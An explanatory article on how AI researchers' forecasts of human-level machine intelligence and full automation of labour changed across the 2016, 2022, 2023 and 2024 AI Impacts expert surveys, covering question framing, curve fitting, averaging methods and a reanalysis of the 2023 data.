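# How AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI changed between the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys

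## What did the surveys ask, and who answered?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks published AI researchers to forecast when machines will be able to do the work that people do. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, has run it four times: in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace led all four rounds, each time putting almost the same questions to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. The 50% year is the year by which their combined forecast gives machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2061 in the first round and, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 2042 in the latest.

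*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, argues that people who build AI know its past and can make educated guesses about its future. It adds that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that also affect the pace of progress.

Each survey is named for the year in which people answered it. Repeated surveys can show whether opinion is changing only if their questions stay consistent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that the team has used almost entirely identical questions in every survey, apart from new questions and small edits that keep the task descriptions accurate. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 questionnaire, 32 matched the 2022 wording. The team even kept tasks from 2016 that AI systems might already have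 mastered. These look odd to anyone who doesn't know the survey's history, but dropping them would have prevented comparison with earlier answers on those tasks.

This strictness matters because researchers' answers shift with the wording. If one wave had redefined human-level AI, nobody could tell whether a different forecast reflected a change of opinion or the new definition. A follow-up survey that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019 has this problem because it reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Older polls can't extend the series backwards either. Donald Michie's 1972 poll and the 2012–13 survey described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked different questions of different samples. By January 2015 AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI,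 and they did not all mean quite the same thing by the term.

In 2023, Grace's team rearranged the order and flow of the questions and invited authors from more venues. The team also draws up a new list of recent authors for each wave rather than returning to the same people, so the 2022 and 2023 results come from different groups, with an unknown amount of overlap.

### Every task, or every job

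The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that drafts contracts better than a lawyer but costs more to run does not meet this definition. Neither does a machine that outperforms people at nearly every task but can't do plumbing.

The definition comes with two instructions. Respondents should ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and they should "think feasibility, not adoption". The forecast is for the year in which machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A ban on robot surgeons would not delay HLMI, and neither would hospitals being slow to buy them. An HLMI date is therefore not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, which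 could be much later.

HLMI respondents also have to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their forecasts therefore exclude the possibility that, for example, a major war halts research for decades. An unconditional forecast would presumably be later.

AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same prospect in terms of jobs. It defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. The jury exception and the emphasis on feasibility apply here too, but the assumption that science continues undisrupted does not.

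Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question also follows a series of questions about specific jobs. Respondents first estimated when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. They therefore reached the FAOL question having just considered the hardest job to automate they could think of.

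In survey after survey, respondents have placed FAOL decades after HLMI. Grace and colleagues find this surprising because a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The HLMI question got more answers (1,714 in 2023, against 774 for FAOL), and press coverage usually leads with HLMI.

### Two ways to ask for a date

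No respondent answers either question with a single date. Each gives three pairs of a year and a probability, which amount to three points on a probability curve: for each future year, the chance that the event has happened by then. AI Impacts collects the pairs in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities framing the team supplies the probabilities and the respondent fills in the years. Condensed, the HLMI version comes to this:

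> How many years from now until HLMI has a 10% chance of existing? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?

In the fixed-years framing the team supplies the years and the respondent fills in the probabilities:

> How likely is it that HLMI will exist 10 years from now? 20 years from now? 40 years from now?

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives those intervals for HLMI. Grace and colleagues describe 10, 20 and 50 years as the usual intervals for the survey's timing questions.

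The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years formats collect different information, although for a perfectly consistent forecaster they would be the same question asked in reverse. Suppose two people both think HLMI is about sixty years off. The one given fixed probabilities writes 60 next to 50%, directly giving a 50% year. The one given fixed years writes perhaps 3%, 10% and 30%, and never gives a 50% year. Analysts have to extrapolate it from those three answers, well beyond the last year on the form.

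Each framing went to a random half of the respondents, who kept it for the whole survey to limit confusion. Early waves showed that answers were sensitive to the framing, so AI Impacts kept both in every later wave. It pools the two in the dates it publishes.

### What "feasible" means for a milestone

Nobody can yet check a forecast of HLMI against events, but some of the milestone forecasts can be checked. The milestones are specific tasks, 39 of them in 2023, and respondents forecast when each would become feasible. Some are everyday tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from the instructions. Others are typical student work, such as writing a good high school history essay or simple Python code from a specification and a few examples. A few are very hard for anyone, such as winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

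Grace and colleagues define a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs in the field could, if it chose to, get it working "in less than a year". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a task such as laundry could be feasible for years without any system on the market that does it. Cost hardly matters to this definition, whereas HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people.

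This makes the forecasts harder to score. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but gives only the latest possible date when it became so. If a lab shows a system in March that took eight months to build, the milestone was feasible by the previous July, and perhaps well before that. A task that nobody has demonstrated may still have been feasible, so somebody has to judge whether a rich lab could have done it had it tried.

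Each respondent saw only four of the tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. To keep the whole questionnaire to about 15 minutes, the survey software sends each person down a random path, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it, leaving aside demographics, free-text boxes and follow-ups. The small counts on single questions are therefore not a sign that people skipped them, as critics have assumed. The total of 2,778 researchers is the wrong sample size to quote for a single forecast.

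### The four waves

AI Impacts emails its survey to every researcher who published at certain venues in roughly the previous year and whose address it can find. In 2016 and 2022, the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, the two big general machine learning conferences. From 2023, they also included ICLR, another machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

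| Wave | Field dates | Venues | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | – | somewhat higher than in 2023 |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | 738 | – |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% |

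The 2016 wave seems to have been the smallest. The first three waves all asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and the question drew 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. These counts are only a rough guide to the size of each wave, because they also depend on how many people the software showed the question to.

The 2023 wave is the best documented. The team found addresses for 92% of the authors on its list, shuffled them, and set aside two pilot groups of 1,003 people each. It offered payment to only one group, compared how many replied in each, and then offered everyone $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. AI Impacts dates the pilot to October 11 to 15 and the main mailing to October 15, while Grace and colleagues count the survey from October 5. In total, 1,607 emails bounced or failed. The 15% response rate is a share of the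 addresses that worked and counts anyone who answered at least one question, though 95% of respondents finished the survey.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the team wanted to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk and putting off everyone else. The team also sent a pre-announcement and a series of reminders for the same reason. Those who declined might still have answered differently, and this could affect the results more at a 10% response rate than at 15%.

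AI Impacts published the 2024 wave in September 2026, but its own write-up did not turn up in searches, so the figures in the last row come from Portfolio's report of October 4. The Czech technology site SMARTmania also reports that about a tenth of those contacted replied, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (roughly, "There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs"). Its article covers the same survey, so it is a check on Portfolio's reading but not a second source of data.

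The 1,580 responses in that row are those left after AI Impacts found that it had invited some people by mistake and removed them, which cut the responses by nearly a quarter. The 10% response rate is from before that removal. The rate among the people AI Impacts meant to invite could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the 19,874 invitations were sent by mistake.

According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample does not represent the AI industry as a whole and probably gives too little weight to researchers at the leading AI companies. Those companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years, and only authors who publish there are invited. The method may therefore be worst at reaching the people closest to the most capable systems. The results were published 21 months after the survey, so the answers could not reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

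## How do hundreds of answers become one date?

AI Impacts cleans the answers, fits a probability curve to each person's three year-probability pairs, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the 2023 survey, this calculation turned 1,714 people's answers into 2047 as the year by which HLMI is 50% likely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used this method on the 2016 survey, and the 2022 and 2023 analyses kept it.

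The cleaning is mostly routine. In 2023 the team had 17,793 answers to timing questions. It dropped 555 because they gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, and 568 because they were incomplete. If someone wrote 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It replaced answers such as "never" with 100,000,000 years in 2023, whereas in 2022 it had used the longest answer that any other respondent gave. This difference has little effect on comparisons between the two waves because of how the answers are averaged.

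### One curve per person

Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. What chance does that person give it within 30? To fill such gaps, the team assumes that each person's beliefs follow a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\,du$$

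where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale, θ, stretches the curve: doubling it doubles the 10% year, the 50% year and the 90% year alike. The shape, *k*, sets how widely those dates spread around the middle. At *k* = 1 the curve is exponential, which means that if the event hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. Above 1, that chance starts low and rises, so the dates bunch together. Take two people who both put the 50% point at 15 years. With a shape of 1, the 10% and 90% points are at about 2 and 50 years. With a shape of 4, they are at about 7 and 27.

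For each person, the software picks the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the three stated probabilities and the curve. The person with 5, 20 and 50 years gets a shape of about 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years. That curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at roughly 5, 20 and 53 years. It misses the 50-year answer slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't, in general, pass through three points. It puts the chance within 30 years at about 68%.

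Fitting curves also lets the team pool answers from the two framings. When a fixed-years respondent's three probabilities all fall well short of 50%, the team extrapolates from the fitted curve to find the 50% year, so that year depends heavily on the gamma formula.

### Averaging probabilities, not years

The aggregate forecast is the plain average of all *n* individual curves:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

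For each future year, the software averages the probabilities on everyone's curves. In the 2023 survey, this average reached 50% after 24 years, which gives a date of 2047.

A few huge answers would swamp a simple average of everyone's 50% years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could name dates far in the future but not far in the past. The gap is much larger in the 2023 survey. Among the 875 people who received the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Four answers of "never", entered as 100,000,000 years each, would be enough to produce that mean.

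Averaging probabilities avoids this. A person who answers "never" contributes roughly zero to the average in every year that matters, and so does a person who answers "ten thousand years". No one can contribute less than zero, so the number used to code "never" has little effect. Grace and colleagues confirm that their 2023 results were insensitive to the number they chose.

### Five respondents

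Very late answers still affect the aggregate date. Suppose only five people had answered, and their probability curves were all exponential and reached 50% after 5, 10, 15, 200 and 500 years. The average of those curves reaches 50% after about 22.5 years. If the fourth person changed their answer from 200 years to 15, the aggregate would fall to about 14.5 years.

| Respondent | 50% point before | Chance within 22.5 years | 50% point after | Chance within 14.5 years |
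|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 96% | 5 years | 87% |
| B | 10 years | 79% | 10 years | 63% |
| C | 15 years | 65% | 15 years | 49% |
| D | 200 years | 8% | 15 years | 49% |
| E | 500 years | 3% | 500 years | 2% |
| Average | | 50% | | 50% |

In the first case, D and E add almost nothing, so A, B and C have to average about 80% before the group average reaches 50%. That takes until year 22.5. Once D joins them, the four need to average only about 62%.

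C is the median respondent both times and answers 15 years each time, yet the aggregate date moved eight years closer. Someone who saw only the two aggregate dates might conclude that researchers across the field had changed their minds.

The aggregate depends on how many people give very late answers, but hardly at all on how late those answers are. If E had said 5,000 years instead of 500, the first aggregate would have risen only from 22.5 to about 23.3 years. If a share *s* of respondents give an event practically no chance, the rest must give it an average probability of 0.5/(1 − *s*) before the aggregate reaches 50%. That is 56% when the share is 10% and 83% when it is 40%. If more than half the sample effectively answers "never", the aggregate never reaches 50%.

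Averaging affects the far end of the curve more than the middle. The averaged curve of the first five people reaches 90% after about 660 years, compared with 50 years for C. Even after D changes their forecast, it takes 500 years.

A real wave has hundreds of respondents, so one person can't do this, but a modest change in the share of very late answers can. Such a change doesn't seem to explain the drop between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the two waves using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The 50% answer for HLMI still came 12.5 years sooner in 2023 among people given the fixed-probabilities framing.

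In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the median of the averaged curve, the point with half of the curve's probability on each side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports it as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047", which is easy to read as the median researcher's answer. The median answers themselves depended on how the question was framed. Researchers asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, or 2043, while those asked for probabilities at set numbers of years gave a median of 50% for the 40-year mark, or 2063.

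### What changes if someone else does the analysis

The gamma distribution and the mean are not the only options, and the choice could affect the result. To test this, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 timing data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). He fitted more flexible curves to individuals' answers, combined them using the median instead of the mean, merged HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, and charted how much respondents disagree.

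Adamczewski makes a good case against the gamma distribution. Nobody had justified the choice, he writes, and it overrides what some respondents said. One person thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which multiplies the odds by 777. This happens partly because the least-squares rule treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%. When the gamma can't match all three of a respondent's points, it tends to fit two well and the third badly. Adamczewski estimates that over 15% of the fits are extremely poor. His own curves pass exactly through all three points.

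The averaged curve barely changed with a different distribution in place of the gamma, or with a fitting rule that penalizes misses near 0% and 100% more heavily than least squares does. He admits that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable. In the worst fits, the curve missed the 10% or the 90% point but never the 50% point, which may help explain why the 50% year in particular changes so little.

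Switching from the mean to the median has a larger effect. For each future year, Adamczewski takes the middle probability among all respondents instead of the average. In every question he examined, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it. Using the median therefore moves early dates later and late dates earlier, which makes the forecast look more certain.

| Analysis of the 2023 wave | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
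|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows come from Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, which gives 2110 for FAOL, while Grace and colleagues published 2116. The 80% year of 2843 is a real example of the five-respondent problem. Most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened by 2500, but a sizable minority still give it little chance, which keeps the mean probability far below the median.

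The date in this table moves from 2047 to 2073 because Adamczewski merges HLMI with FAOL, whose dates are much later, not because he uses the median. He notes that when he keeps the two questions apart, his method and the original one give very similar 50% years. He gives the two questions equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers, which are fewer. A different weighting would move the merged date closer to the HLMI date or the FAOL date.

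He merges the two dates because, he argues, the two questions should in principle get the same answer, and people will remember only one number anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. So publishing both dates has mostly meant that readers see only the earlier one. But a merged date hides how different the answers to the two questions were, and he is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

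### Mean or median?

Adamczewski is even less sure about the median, rating his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low" and calling the mean "a reasonable option". He chose the median because it is mathematically convenient. Taking the middle probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the middle year for each probability, which isn't true of means.

Adamczewski's main complaint is that the mean barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If two people say 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If they say 0.1% and 10%, it is 5.05%, although the first person's probability is ten times lower. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% and 1.0% in these cases. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many respondents' curves are practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. When he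 capped extreme probabilities to get around this, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as though nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information, especially when the survey itself asks for the years in which the probability reaches 10% and 90%.

The mean still has advantages. It mutes extreme answers, which is good if they are mostly overconfident. It also has a clear meaning, because it is the forecast you would get by picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date from that person's curve. Disagreement between experts therefore stays in the result as uncertainty. If a tenth of the sample thinks HLMI is nearly here, the mean gives that view some weight in the early years, whereas the median can ignore it.

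The median can also mislead when opinion splits into camps. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and many others put it near 100%. If everyone were in one of these two groups, raising the upper group's share from 49% to 51% would move the median from near 0% to near 100%, but the mean by only about two percentage points.

In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues point out that combined forecasts tend to beat those of a randomly chosen individual. That supports combining the answers, but it doesn't settle whether to use a mean or a median. Nobody can check which is more accurate until HLMI arrives. When comparing waves, it is probably safer to compute both, since a fall in the mean but not the median would suggest the kind of shift that D caused.

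In a short notice, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommends the reanalysis report and its open-source code, which it plans to use for later waves. Portfolio gives separate HLMI and FAOL dates for 2024, so the merged forecast has not replaced them, but Portfolio gives no details of how AI Impacts combined the individual curves. If the method did change, that could explain part of the gap between 2047 and 2042.

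### Three kinds of spread

Charts of the survey results contain several ranges that look alike and mean different things.

A single respondent's uncertainty is the span between the years they give for a 10% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A respondent who gave both median answers would therefore have a span of 45 years.

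Respondents also disagreed with each other. In the same group, the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 7 at the 15th percentile and 50 at the 85th. In the fixed-years framing, the chance of HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% at the 15th percentile to 95% at the 85th. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than settled differences of opinion, but it is wide even so. The published charts only hinted at it, by drawing a few randomly chosen individual curves behind the average. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of all the curves. When he tried shading the middle 95%, it covered almost the entire chart.

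The 95% confidence band around the averaged curve is a separate measure and much narrower. The 2016 team drew a new sample from the actual respondents 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the averaged curve each time. For each year, the band contains the middle 95% of the results. It measures how much the average would vary if chance had picked a slightly different set of people from the same pool. It doesn't measure how unsure those people are, how much they disagree, or whether the people who ignored the invitation think differently.

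The band narrows roughly with the square root of the sample size. The HLMI question had 461 usable answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, so the 2023 band should be about half as wide even if opinion was just as scattered. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the thinner 2023 band reflects the larger sample, not converging predictions.

The averaged curve's 10–90% range reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. The variance of the averaged forecast equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual mean dates. This matters to modelers because they usually use the averaged curve's range as their input.

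If each of the five respondents were copied a hundred times, 500 people would give the same five sets of answers. Each person would be as unsure as before, and A and E would be as far apart. The averaged curve would still reach 50% after 22.5 years, but the confidence band would be about a tenth as wide.

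## How far did the date move from one survey to the next?

The 50% year for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next two and a half years it moved 18 years earlier, to 2042. The 50% year for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

| Wave | HLMI 10% year | HLMI 50% year | HLMI horizon | FAOL 50% year | FAOL horizon |
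|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. AI Impacts' web page for the 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the words "sooner than we thought" later in its title. That fits the direction of Portfolio's figures, but the page gives no dates to check them against. Each horizon in the table is the 50% year minus the survey year.

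### Date and horizon

Portfolio correctly reports that the horizon for HLMI shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18, between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those 27 years are due to the passage of time, since someone who forecast 2061 in both surveys would have had a horizon of 45 years in 2016 and 37 in 2024. The other 19 years come from respondents forecasting an earlier date.

| Between waves | Years that passed | HLMI date moved earlier by | Horizon shrank by |
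|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 8 | 19 | 27 |

The number of years left until the forecast date is useful for planning, but it shrinks over time even when nobody revises their forecast. The date is therefore a better measure of whether opinion changed.

Opinion can change slightly even when the date does not. Suppose someone in 2016 thought HLMI was equally likely to arrive in any year that began without it, and put the 50% point at 2061. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2022 and nothing else has affected their view, their 50% point is still 45 years off, which now means 2067. Someone who thinks the yearly chance rises over time would also move their date later, but by less than six years. So if the 2016 and 2022 samples are comparable, the 2022 respondents had probably come to expect slightly faster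 progress than the one-year move suggests.

### 2059 or 2060?

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while the journal paper gives 2060. AI Impacts published 2059 in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2024 preprint of their paper that small code changes and better data cleaning later shifted the result slightly. The journal paper also gives a 37-year horizon for 2022, which matches the older date of 2059.

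Cleaning the data again moved the 2022 date by one year. This makes little difference to the drop between 2022 and 2023, which is large whether it is twelve years or thirteen. But the published date also moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so that change is too small to read anything into.

### The two dates shrank in proportion

In its January 2024 summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades. The range is wide because the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

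Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI and FAOL horizons fell by nearly the same proportion, 37% and 35%. The 10% year for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but that cut the wait from seven years to four, a fall of about 40% (a loose figure, because the years are rounded). It is roughly as if respondents in 2023 had the same picture of the future as those in 2022, but expected everything to happen about one and a half times as fast. The proportions were similar again between 2023 and 2024, when the HLMI horizon fell by 25% and the FAOL horizon by 20%.

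The period from 2016 to 2022 doesn't fit this pattern. The HLMI horizon fell by 16% while the FAOL horizon rose by 18%. Noise is a more likely explanation for at least part of this than news about AI, which would be hard to square with forecasts moving in opposite directions. AI Impacts now lists only 352 respondents for 2016, and a small sample affects FAOL most because a sizable minority give it almost no chance. The FAOL date therefore probably varies more than the HLMI date for reasons unrelated to AI.

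Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance moved 20 years earlier, but the year for a 10% chance moved later. Respondents had come to think it less likely that machines could do every job soon, but more likely that they could by the early 2100s.

The averaged curve for FAOL reached a 50% chance in 2136 in the 2016 survey and in 2116 in the 2023 survey. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues list the median answers, which were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Counted from 2016, the 100-year median also gives 2116, so comparing it with the 2023 curve would make it look as if the forecast had not changed.

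The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has also varied. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The 2024 gap is the smallest so far, but it is still three times as long as the forecast time until HLMI.

### Could the drop be chance?

Grace and colleagues tested whether chance differences between the samples could explain the fall between 2022 and 2023. They used Yuen's test, which compares the trimmed means of two groups and doesn't assume that their answers are equally spread out.

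The test gave p = .0001 for HLMI and p = .0052 for FAOL. Loosely, if researchers in both years had held the same views, chance in who answered would produce a difference that large about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and once in 190 for FAOL. Respondents answered in years from the survey, so about one year of the difference again comes from the time between surveys, which is too little to matter for HLMI.

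Both tests cover only the people who received the fixed-probabilities framing, about half of the sample. This leaves the fixed-years half untested.

The limited evidence for the fixed-years respondents also points to an earlier date. In 2023 they put even odds of HLMI 34 years away. Grace and colleagues point out that this is shorter than the 37 years in the 2022 forecast, which combined both framings. This comparison understates the change, because the fixed-years framing produced later dates in 2022 as well, so the 2022 figure for that group alone must have been more than 37 years. Without the exact figure, we can't tell whether the fixed-years forecast fell by as much as the fixed-probabilities one.

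A small p-value also doesn't show why the answers changed. It suggests that the people surveyed in 2022 and 2023 had different opinions, but it would be just as small if AI Impacts had reached people in 2023 who already expected human-level AI sooner.

Portfolio reports no test of the move from 2047 to 2042. This five-year shift is less certain to reflect a real change than the thirteen-year shift before it, because it is smaller and AI Impacts analyzed answers from fewer people in 2024 than in 2023. However, it continues in the same direction, and the FAOL date also moved earlier.

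### Milestones moved much less

In 2023, respondents put the 50% year within ten years for all but six of the 39 milestones. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks repeated from 2022 and later for the other 11. On average, the 50% year for these tasks moved 1.0 years earlier.

The standard deviation of those 32 changes was 2.0 years, so a typical task could easily have moved a year or more in either direction. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 for the average. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, gives about 0.35, so they may have calculated it differently. With either standard error, the average is well away from zero.

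The average task date moved one year earlier, compared with thirteen for HLMI, but a task expected in eight years can't move thirteen years earlier. More than a year also passed between the surveys, so the average wait shrank by a bit over two years, a sizable cut for tasks mostly expected within ten years.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones. They describe all 32 repeated tasks in their preprint as dating back to 2016, apart from small edits, so the 18 may be only some of the tasks they could have compared.

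Part of this slippage comes from how the question works. Respondents forecast from the day of the survey, so they can't name a year in the past. If people in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, anyone who thinks in 2022 that it still isn't has to give a later date, however fast they think AI is moving. The same can happen with a task AI has already mastered. Unless nearly all respondents know this and say so, the combined forecast lands a few years after the survey, which is later than the 2016 forecast. HLMI doesn't have this problem because its date is still decades off. The 15 later dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI.

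The forecasts for the four jobs are also mixed. All four dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for AI researchers moved by 25 years. But the 2023 dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were still later than in the 2016 survey, and only the date for AI researchers was earlier.

Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than those in earlier surveys, but views about what would follow it hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median respondent also continued to give about even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do research rapidly speed up further progress, is broadly correct.

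### What happened between the 2022 and 2023 waves

In the fourteen months between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added an AI chat to its Bing search engine, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Two open letters also drew wide attention in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called on labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments in the US, the UK and the EU began to work on regulation.

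ChatGPT may well be the main reason the forecast moved thirteen years earlier, but the surveys don't test this. ChatGPT reached every researcher at about the same time, so there is no group that missed it to compare with the others. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from a wider set of venues, which changed the mix of people asked.

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. So technical progress doesn't reliably lead researchers in the field to forecast an earlier date. They may have expected those advances, or using a chatbot every day may affect people's forecasts more than reading papers does.

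The surveys asked respondents whether their own area of AI had advanced more in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The four-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is smaller than might be expected if ChatGPT had convinced researchers that progress had suddenly sped up, but it doesn't rule that out. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so one surprising year wouldn't necessarily change their answer.

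About fourteen months also separate the 2023 survey from the one in December 2024. AI companies kept releasing stronger models during that time, yet the HLMI date moved only five years earlier, compared with thirteen between the previous two surveys. Some slowing was to be expected because the horizon was already shorter. But if the horizon had shrunk by the same proportion as it did between 2022 and 2023, the 2024 survey's date would have been about 2039, three years earlier than the one Portfolio reports.

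## How much does the wording of the question change the date?

In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 2040 or 2057, depending on how the question was framed. Grace and colleagues report a horizon of 17 years for respondents who received the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years for those who received the fixed-years framing. The published date of 2047 pools the two groups. The 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between 2022 and 2023. The gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023 was 69 years, more than five times as large as that move.

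AI Impacts worded its questions the same way in both years, which is the usual reason given for expecting the distortion to cancel out. Whether it does depends on what causes these gaps and on whether they stay the same size.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts (2022) put the same assumption, that science continues undisrupted, above both versions of the HLMI question and assigned people to a version at random. The difference between the two groups' answers is therefore almost certainly due to the question's format.

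*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives the 2022 horizons for each framing, but the journal paper doesn't.

| HLMI horizon | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 29 years | 17 years | 12 years shorter |
| Fixed years | 46 years | 34 years | 12 years shorter |
| Gap between framings | 17 years | 17 years | none |

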